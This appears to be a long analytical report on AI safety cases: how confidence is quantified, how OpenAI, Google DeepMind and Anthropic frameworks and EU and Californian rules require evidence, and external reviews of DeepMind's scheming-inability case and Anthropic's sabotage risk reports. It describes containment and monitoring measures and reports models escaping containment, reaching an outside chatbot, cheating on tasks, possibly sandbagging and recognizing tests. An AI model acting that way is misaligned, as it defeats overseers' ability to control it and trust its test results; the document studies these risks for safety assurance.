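|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Staff revise the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The AI goes offline within 1 day after that | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A seventh number, 0.8, is the confidence that these steps follow one another without delay. The argument works only if all seven components hold.

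Barrett and colleagues took two ways of combining the numbers from Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases. In the sum-of-doubts method, one subtracts each confidence from 1 to get a doubt, adds up the doubts, and subtracts the total from 1:

$$P(\text{claim}) \geq 1 - (d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_7)$$

Here the doubts come to 1.5, which would make the confidence −0.5. Since a probability can't be negative, the answer is 0. In the product method, one multiplies the confidences together:

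$$P(\text{claim}) = (1-d_1)(1-d_2)\cdots(1-d_7)$$

This gives about 0.17, or roughly 0.2.

The two methods give different results because they assume different things about how the doubts are related. The sum of doubts gives a minimum that holds however they are related, although Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions. It allows for the worst case, in which the doubts never overlap and each one reduces confidence by its full amount. The product is exact if the seven components are independent. They probably aren't, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, because the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown may all depend on the same budget and the same people. If one understaffed team would cause all the failures together, the doubts overlap and the true confidence is higher than the product, but no higher than the weakest component, which is 0.6. With these inputs,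 the confidence could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, depending on facts about the organization that the seven numbers don't include.

Bloomfield and Rushby defend multiplication on different grounds. They argue that assessors normally judge each part of a case assuming the rest of it is true, so each number is already a conditional probability, and multiplying conditional probabilities is correct even without independence. That seems right if assessors do think this way, but when asked how reliable a shutdown procedure is, few people would first imagine that the monitoring had worked perfectly.

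The methods agree closely when confidence is high. Barrett and colleagues calculated that for the whole fragment to reach 95% confidence, each of its seven components would need 99.29% by the sum of doubts or 99.27% by the product. They doubt that anyone could reach such levels for claims about future attacks. A full case would have more components, and if it had 70, each would need about 99.93%.

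Both methods tend to give more thorough arguments lower scores. If a developer splits one vague step into five precise ones, the argument improves, but the calculated confidence usually falls because there are more steps to doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the figure by hand to compensate, which helps but makes the figure harder for others to reproduce. If a regulator set a minimum score, developers would have a reason to submit short, vague arguments.

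Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety case arguments. By altering the proposers' own examples, Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from every method. Bloomfield and Rushby think their own method should do better, because assessors check that the argument is logically sound before putting numbers on it. Barrett and colleagues describe another study, in which 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

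The numbers are more useful for comparison, which is how Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using them. The cyber example had two known defeaters: a record of earlier attacks that had gone unnoticed for many weeks, and evidence that staff under pressure to keep the system running had not followed the shutdown procedure. With the invented inputs, resolving the first would raise the overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the second would raise it only to 0.20. A safety team with time for one investigation would have some reason to start with the monitoring, but much less reason to report the 0.17 to its board as a measure of how safe the system was.

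### When a second argument helps

Confidence falls so quickly in the cyber example because every part of the argument must hold. A developer can raise confidence by finding a second, separate reason to believe the same claim. Barrett and colleagues mention two ways to notice new attacks, through automated monitoring of criminal chat groups and through shared reports from companies' security teams. If each has a 0.6 chance of being good enough alone, and the two are independent, the chance that neither is good enough is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so confidence in this part rises from 0.6 to 0.84. By the product method, confidence in the whole fragment rises from 0.17 to about 0.24.

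Safety engineers have long been interested in this approach, and Littlewood and Bloomfield (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, brought it to a conference on control systems for nuclear plants. How much it helps depends on how different the two arguments are. Barrett and colleagues, following Bloomfield and Rushby, express this as a ratio. If *C* is the claim and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the first and second pieces of evidence, then

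$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}$$

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence raises confidence. It is large when someone who has seen the first piece would expect the second if the claim were true, but would otherwise find it surprising.

For example, suppose the coding agent has passed one set of tests and a reviewer is 80% confident that it is safe. The same team then runs a similar set. A safe agent would certainly pass again, but an unsafe agent that passed the first set would have a 90% chance of passing the second. The overall chance of a pass is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 98%, so a pass raises the reviewer's confidence only to about 82%. If a different team ran the second set using different methods, and an unsafe agent had only a 30% chance of passing, a pass would raise the reviewer's confidence to about 93%.

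*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) expresses this distinction in numbers. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With the usual settings, *r* results in favour and *s* against give an uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). Eight favourable results and none against give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Eight more favourable results from an independent source reduce the uncertainty to about 0.11. If the two sources rely on the same underlying evidence, a different rule averages them, and the uncertainty stays at 0.2. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1, so an unfinished safety case like RobotCorp's can show a claim as "unknown" without an invented probability.

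People tend to be optimistic when they judge whether two sources of evidence are independent. Littlewood and Strigini described experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs were hard for all the teams. AI safety arguments can also share a weakness. Tests showing that a model can't carry out an attack and tests showing that it wouldn't attempt one may look like separate arguments, but both are worthless if the model recognizes tests and adjusts its behaviour. Physically isolating the model from the internet would be a better second argument because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves when it believes it is unobserved, but isolation would rule out most of the uses people want the model for.

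## What do frontier AI developers have to show at each stage today?

Isolating a model disrupts little while it is still in training, because no customers are using it yet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and relies heavily on that barrier. Once its staff start using a model for ordinary work, OpenAI removes the barrier and needs other evidence that the model is safe.

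Companies write their own frontier safety frameworks, which set much of the evidence they must show. European and Californian law now adds duties to have such a framework and act on it. These rules can be compared with staged classes, although nobody designed them that way. Some require more evidence as a model gets closer to wide use. A few address how confident the developer is or what it may claim.

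### Duties that depend on capability

Company frameworks have mostly based developers' duties on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (second version, 2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a lower threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards against severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical, as Astra did in cybersecurity, also needs them during development. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

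So the development phase matters mainly because more dangerous models need safeguards earlier. This is sensible protection, but it means the developer of a Critical model has to make the hardest argument, that its safeguards are sufficient, while the model is still changing and the evidence is least mature. A prudent owner of a chemical plant, by contrast, waits until a project is well defined before committing the full budget.

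Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. Its third version, from September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one.

Anthropic moved away from this design in February 2026, with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, the company had committed to pause training if it could not put the safeguards for the next capability level in place. Such conditions for halting were once common in these frameworks, as METR found in an early comparison. Version 3 relies more on a public roadmap of safety goals and on regular risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models given their abilities and safeguards. Regular reports have the advantage that a developer cannot avoid them by rating a model just below a threshold. But if reports were required only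 on a fixed schedule, a model could go from training to wide use between two of them.

Capability thresholds also fail when a developer misjudges its own model. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July 2026, because it had underestimated what the model could do. In August, it made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (the word fragments it reads and writes). The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and requires about 20% more computing power.

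If a duty depends on a model's capability, developers can misapply it when they estimate capability wrongly, and an underestimate can exempt a model that should be covered. The development phase is much easier to observe, because anyone at the company can find out whether staff are using a model yet. This seems a good reason to keep some duties tied to phase, even though phase is a cruder guide to danger.

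OpenAI announced in the same month that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Most of the text dated from December 2023 and, in the company's view, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

### Before and during training

The guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026 deal with training itself. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, the safety case for a run of reinforcement learning has to cover three parts of the system:

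- **Alignment training.** People and automated tools review the training data, and AI agents look for faulty exercises in which a model could score well by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognizes tests and adjusts its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Several layers of security protect both the sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which the model runs, and the research systems that host it. Testers keep attacking these layers to find holes. The company stores records of what its agents do in training, evaluation and internal use, in a form that no one can alter afterwards.
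- **Monitoring.** The monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds. Priority alerts have a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges one in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

Developers should have to track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, because a clean test record is weak evidence if the model recognized most of the tests. The monitoring requirement is limited because monitors built for "known kinds" of misbehaviour can miss other kinds, just as a readiness assessment can miss technologies that aren't on its list.

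When a team makes a safety case for a training run, someone from another team looks for defeaters (holes in the argument) and independently assesses the risk. That person writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

How much protection three vetoes give depends on how differently the three people think. Suppose that each has a 70% chance of noticing a fatal flaw (an invented figure). If they judge independently, the chance that all three miss it is

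$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027$$

so they stop the run 97% of the time. But all three read the same safety case and the same dissent report. If the flaw appears in neither, they may well miss it together, and three vetoes are then worth little more than one. Vetoes also add up on the other side. If each leader wrongly blocks one sound run in ten, again independently, together they block 27% of sound runs. A company that finds this too expensive will be tempted to choose more agreeable reviewers.

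OpenAI tries to counter that temptation by making the leaders in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. The board's Safety and Security Committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. These protections are useful, but the dissenter still works for the company that wants the run to go ahead. British nuclear inspectors set a higher standard by expecting a team independent of the supplier to carry out the independent checks on safety software.

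Approval can also lapse. OpenAI's guidelines call for a prepared plan to pause every affected training run if someone discovers a problem that might undermine the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability. Approval that can lapse suits AI better than a class awarded once and kept, because the model changes during training and so does what people know about its surroundings.

A misaligned model can affect later models if researchers have used it to write training data or grade other models' answers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) describes a requirement that all such uses be traceable, so that the developer can undo their effects when necessary. In a safety case, evidence about one model may therefore depend on another model's good behaviour, because test results lose much of their value if a misaligned model graded them.

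Under the guidelines, researchers should run experiments to find the cause of a serious case of misalignment. They might remove one ingredient of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears, or rerun the model from the same point to see how often the behaviour recurs. Staff should receive regular updates and be able to apply to see the original records. The company should publish its findings and the changes it has made once the investigation ends, and tell affected outsiders as soon as it can.

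OpenAI was still putting all this into practice when it published the guidelines, and it conceded that each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. The larger gap is in the standard of proof, because the guidelines specify who may stop a run but leave each leader to decide how much confidence a run needs. The dissent report is the closest thing to a statement of confidence, since it adds a second risk assessment to the training team's own. If both assessments were numerical, the difference between them would give reviewers a rough idea of how uncertain the risk is.

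### From sealed research to staff use

In November 2026, OpenAI described four kinds of protection that it uses at all three of its stages: aligning the model, containing it, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring what it does. If one fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it, or at least warn somebody in time. 日本時事新聞 reports that the emphasis changes from stage to stage. The last column of this table is an inference about what a safety case would have to show at each stage.

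| Stage | Main protections | Claim that carries most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Containment; monitoring | The model can't get out, and staff can stop it |
| Internal deployment | Alignment; classifiers; monitoring | The model behaves well with real access, and staff would notice if it didn't |
| External deployment | Alignment; classifiers; investigations afterwards | The model behaves well even for users who want it to do harm |

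During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it surrounds the model with three barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model can access, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer it runs on, and a boundary around the whole cluster blocks internet access. Groups of the company's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. A central system called Control Room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, regardless of what code the researchers have written. Output also stops if Control Room fails.

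Some of these claims are unusually well suited to statistical testing. Engineers can order a stop as often as they like, and the switch can't detect that it is being tested. By the formula for a run without failures, 3,000 successful drills would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the stop order fails less than once in 1,000 times. The containment claim is harder to support, because tests on today's models can't show what ways out a more capable model would find. In September a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a badly configured part of the network, although monitors noticed within 15 minutes.

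Before staff can use a model outside the sandbox, it has to undergo tests of its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. For example, a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing this. Some tests look for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of real work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to measure how the new model tends to behave.

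Replays partly solve the problem of realism because their tasks came from people doing real work. But they can't include kinds of tasks that nobody had yet given to an earlier model, and people soon give a more capable model new kinds of tasks.

Once staff have access, the model runs behind the same cyberattack and biological weapons classifiers as the public version. OpenAI monitors all of the model's activity, especially for attempts to send confidential data out of the company. By default, staff who use Codex also have a reviewer program that sends risky actions back to them for a decision.

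Google DeepMind's framework also covers this phase, for one kind of danger. The company already reviewed a safety case before external launches of models that had reached a critical capability level. In September 2025 it extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### Release and afterwards

When OpenAI releases a model, some users will try to make it misbehave, so the company adds evidence about attacks. An automated system searches for ways around the safeguards, and outside organizations test the most capable models. OpenAI publishes the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. It also reviews the alerts its monitors raised during internal use to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

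That last step is the clearest case of evidence accumulating from phase to phase. Staff use produces a record that did not exist during research, which the developer uses when deciding whether to release the model. A reactor's final safety report builds on the preliminary one in a similar way, but for AI models, nobody outside the company decides whether the record is long enough.

Outsiders are getting closer to seeing that record. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, rules for settling disputes, conflict-of-interest disclosures, and cooling-off periods. Assessors who can talk to employees and examine the monitoring should be able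 to judge whether evidence is fit to use, which is hard to do with access only to the finished model.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds the safety case for that level adequate. The company revisits the safety case if new information undermines it. Of the three developers' processes, this is the closest to the safety engineering pattern of argument, independent decision and later revision. However, the framework sets no numerical threshold for "adequate", and the governance body is part of Google.

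After release, OpenAI relies more on investigation. AI agents and human staff look for users who are attempting cyberattacks, trying to make biological weapons, or copying the model's abilities into another model. They can combine clues from several accounts, which a filter on a single conversation can't do. The company reserves some of its strongest cyber and biology capabilities for vetted defenders and researchers. It investigates any safeguard failure, even if nobody was harmed, and any employee can propose publishing the case. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that may also review decisions at each stage, settles disagreements about whether to publish.

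The required evidence changes in kind as well as in amount across the stages. Early safety cases are mostly about containment, and later ones are mostly about the model itself. This complicates any simple ladder of classes. A Class 3 cost estimate answers the same question as a Class 5 estimate, only better. But even a good containment record is little evidence of how a model will respond to a stranger who asks for help with a virus. The claim that the model itself behaves well is the hardest to support, and it becomes the most important as more people are exposed to the model.

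### A capability limit that moves with confidence

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that developers share a set of limits. OpenAI gives the wish to keep people in control of the future as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the limits would move as confidence in safety improves and as people become more capable. The first safeguard check would cover how well people can monitor the model.

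To tell when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at each of *N* places in a text, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and it falls smoothly as models grow. The measure is hard to fake on text the model has never seen. Scores are comparable only when developers use the same text and count tokens the same way, and perplexity doesn't measure safety. It could show that a review is due, but reviewers would still need a separate way to decide whether the model passes.

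The proposal resembles a confidence ceiling in reverse, because the developer's confidence limits how capable a model it may build. It still needs something like a ceiling on confidence, because if each developer can freely judge its own confidence, the limit on capability will rise whenever a developer feels reassured. OpenAI has yet to specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. An agreement would also have to name who reviews the evidence and who can order a pause.

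The argument for shared limits is better developed. OpenAI points out that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and says its own pause in training had this effect. A common rule would reduce the disadvantage of being cautious and the temptation to overstate confidence, which distorted so many cost estimates.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of human control and help with biological weapons. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognized way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under the Act, the European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

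The Code spreads risk assessment over a model's life. Developers run lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, for example after a certain amount of training computation or when more users gain access. They must complete at least one full assessment before they place the model on the European market. Afterwards they monitor the model in use, and they must update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

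Before deciding whether a risk is acceptable, a developer has to set criteria. These are normally measurable tiers, defined at least partly by capability, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer then compares the model with the tiers and leaves a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that people may get around the safeguards, and that the assessment itself may be wrong. On errors in the assessment, the Code mentions tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

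Here is an invented example. A developer decides that a model enters a dangerous tier when it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model completes 45%. The developer's earlier tests have underestimated models by as much as 10 percentage points, and better tools might add another 8 after release:

$$45 + 10 + 8 = 63$$

The total is above 60, so the developer can't treat the model as safely below the tier. If a second developer had the same score, but its earlier tests had never been more than 3 points too low, its total would be only 56 and it could treat its model as safely below the tier.

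The same test result supports a stronger claim for the developer with the better record. This is almost what a staged class is meant to do, and it involves comparing past estimates with outcomes, which many of the plant owners RAND studied never did. But the Code lets the developer choose the size of the margin, so the first developer could reach the same conclusion as the second by deciding that a margin of 4 points was enough to cover its past errors.

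The Code gives developers more freedom in how they express the result. They must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid of likelihood and impact, or a probability distribution. None of these necessarily includes how confident the developer is in the estimate. In the report to the AI Office, developers must still justify accepting the risk, describe their safety margins, and set out the defeaters, which are the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

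The Code also normally requires independent outside evaluators. A developer can skip them if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched in good time and found nobody qualified. The exception for similar models makes sense for a small update, but like the American rule on reusing reactor test data, it depends on an honest account of the differences.

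### California's reporting duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, focuses more on what developers must publish than on what they must prove. Its most extensive requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, and reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

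The Act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one in which a single incident involving a frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, or before then, it must publish a summary of its assessment of these risks and say how much outsiders contributed to the assessment. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. This second duty is unusual because it gives a government regular information about models the public may not know about.

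The Act neither requires developers to state their confidence nor limits how much they can claim. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

That prohibition could weakly limit how much confidence developers claim. If a developer claimed near-certainty based on a week of tests, a court might ask whether the statement was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but only afterwards, and possibly after the harm. A company can most easily reduce its legal risk by saying less, so the rule may discourage precise claims more than it encourages well-supported ones.

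OpenAI maps its practices onto both regimes in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework applies OpenAI's risk assessments to models deployed externally and, in some cases, to models deployed internally, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, with practices that go beyond what the law requires.

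The most detailed requirements for training are still voluntary, and a company can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Legal requirements are strictest at release. A developer under commercial pressure could weaken its own training rules and still comply with much of what California requires, as long as it published the change and followed the new version.

### Evidence, confidence and ceilings compared

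| Instrument | Does the required evidence grow with phase? | Must the developer state its confidence? | Is there a ceiling on confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Indirectly: more dangerous models need safeguards earlier | No | No |
| OpenAI's training guidelines (September 2026) | They cover training and lead to a pause if the case weakens | Partly: a dissenter gives a second assessment of risk | No, but each reviewing leader has a veto |
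| OpenAI's three stages (November 2026) | Yes, and the kind of evidence changes | No | No |
| OpenAI's shared-limits proposal (November 2026) | It grows with capability, whatever the phase | Implied, with no agreed measure | No: confidence would limit capability |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025 version) | Partly: safety cases for release and some internal use | No | No |
| Anthropic's policy (February 2026 version) | Mainly regular reports | An overall assessment of risk, with no set level of confidence | No |
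| EU Code of Practice | Yes: light tests first, a full assessment before sale | Partly: developers must explain their safety margins | No fixed ceiling, but uncertainty should widen the margin |
| California's frontier AI act | Partly: separate reports on internal use and release | No | No, but misleading statements can bring penalties |

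## How well have published AI safety claims stood up to review?

None of these rules limits how much confidence a developer may claim, so the main check on a published safety claim is close scrutiny of its argument by someone outside the company. Few people have done this at length. The most thorough reviews cover one safety case from Google DeepMind and a series of risk reports from Anthropic. Model misbehavior in the summer of 2026 was also an unplanned test of some developers' assurances.

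### A case that Gemini could not scheme

An AI schemes when it covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way. They did not try to prove that the model was aligned, which would have been much harder. They argued that even a misaligned Gemini would fail, and their argument had two branches:

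- To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of a top human and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind cited earlier research and its own threat modelling.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth, the awareness, or both. DeepMind tested this on stand-in tasks.

If *H* is severe harm, *S* is top-human stealth and *A* is situational awareness, the argument is

$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

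The argument only needs Gemini to lack one of the two abilities, so it still holds if Gemini turns out to have the other. But it also depends on the claim that harm requires both, and it has no fallback if that claim is wrong. If an AI can do severe harm without much stealth, a poor score on the stealth tests is no reassurance.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another, then did their own search for ways the system could cause harm, weighed the evidence and built three counter-arguments. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method and criticised the case for departing from its format,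 but their more serious objections don't depend on the method.

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" and, in another paper, had left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The strength of the claim also varied. The model was "almost certainly incapable" of such harm in the abstract, but "could not" cause it in the diagram of the argument. Only the abstract allows for doubt, and neither version gives a probability.

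The case was also vague about the setting it covered. "Internal deployment" could mean use by DeepMind's own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Search. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the company had relied on the case in deciding to deploy Gemini or had written it as a research exercise. DeepMind cites the case in the model card, a summary it published with the model, but the company's framework describes this approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if the document was only research. However, a company that cites a paper in a model card can expect people to read it as an assurance.

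The reviewers' best objection was to DeepMind's claim that an AI would need stealth to cause harm. DeepMind had based this claim partly on a comparison with people. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers gave two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, which may have cost more than $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after releasing faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes.

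Knight's loss was below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, and both cases were accidents, so neither shows what a saboteur could get past a reviewer. But CrowdStrike's update does show that one accepted change can cause severe harm without concealment. Such harm seems to require only access to the right system and a failure of ordinary checks. The analogy with employees may still hold for plots that need months of secrecy, but the DeepMind claim covered every kind of severe harm.

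The test results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show top-human stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack those abilities in deployment. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. A model that sandbagged could fail both the stealth and the awareness tests, in which case neither result could back up the other.

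The reviewers also questioned how long the claim would stay true. DeepMind expected it to cover Gemini's immediate successors for about four months, but during that time the company's engineers would be working to make the model better at planning and at understanding its circumstances, because customers want both. The reviewers therefore thought the case should state what behaviour would invalidate it.

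They did not quantify their confidence in the case because they thought a figure would mean little while so many defeaters remained open. Two of them did try to measure how strongly each test result supported its claim, and found that the exercise helped their thinking but the numbers were not directly useful.

The reviewers also called the evaluations thoughtful, praised DeepMind's decision to release them openly, and found the argument unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for frontier models. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the field. DeepMind clarified the intended top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the main text of the review includes no reply from the company.

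Many of the doubts came up in the first week of reading, at least once the team pooled its notes. The reviewers say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing anything else. A developer could probably get much of the benefit of such a review in days by asking for it before the decision rather than a year afterwards.

### What a customer inherits

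*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a trial in which some of the same researchers then tried to build on DeepMind's case. They took on roles in RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software. As they worked through the decision, they treated DeepMind's argument as a ready-made component for RobotCorp's own safety case, much as a carmaker relies on a supplier's evidence for a brake sensor.

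The component did not fit, so the team had to withdraw the premise about human oversight that came with it and write a new argument for overseeing the agent's code. Part of that argument was that RobotCorp would take the agent down if something went wrong, which raised three timing problems: staff would take time to respond after detecting a problem, the AI might become more capable while the claim was still in force, and some of its code would already be in robots that customers had bought.

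The researchers judged this case too immature for any confidence figure. RobotCorp could hardly have done much better alone, since it can't test for scheming as thoroughly as the AI's developer can, and frontier developers don't currently give customers component safety cases. The exercise is weak evidence because RobotCorp is fictional and one of the leaders of the DeepMind review also led the exercise.

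### Anthropic's "very low" risk

Anthropic has made comparable claims about several successive models. In the first report, which was a practice run, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the chance that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) noted that no decision under its policy depended on the result. The company published later reports under a policy that requires them.

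| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Current models, including an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

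Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 considered eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model weakening safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company. It also made four general claims about why sabotage was unlikely. METR reviewed the report line by line and graded 15 claims in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with nine, mostly agreed with five, and was uncertain about one, but it found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight of the 15.

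METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR suspected that the model could recognize artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often this happened or what difference it made. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the tests had missed. For example, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked both models in the same way. The arguments against three of the eight routes to catastrophe relied on the alignment tests, so this doubt weakened all three.

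The evidence about what the model could do was even weaker. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR pointed out that the follow-up may have pressured them. Even at face value, 0 out of 16 is compatible with about one employee in six disagreeing, by the formula for a clean run of tests, and employees' opinions are only indirect evidence about a model.

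METR nevertheless accepted the overall rating of "very low but not negligible". One reason was that the public had by then used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or the discovery of a startling new ability, evidence that Anthropic did not have when it decided to release the model. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident without this evidence.

A starker example came in May, when METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic claim, that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that emerged after release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

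These reviews changed what Anthropic published. After seeing a draft of the first one, the company revised its report within a week, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. In one of the significant objections, METR had asked for testable statements about the capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR dropped other objections after private correspondence, so readers have to trust its judgment that the answers were good. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review, a power that METR wants to limit to redactions in future. A regulator would have to settle who holds that power before relying on such reviews, since a favourable review means less if the company could have stopped an unfavourable one.

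### From "very low" to "low"

The "very low" risk category covered six named models before August, while the models' abilities grew considerably. The only public sign of a trend came in April, when Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as higher than for earlier models but still "very low". The categories are also close enough together that Anthropic itself confused them. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its document on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed assessment gave it as "very low".

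In August, Anthropic raised the risk rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Anthropic's argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic said its main claims still implied a very low risk, but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased.

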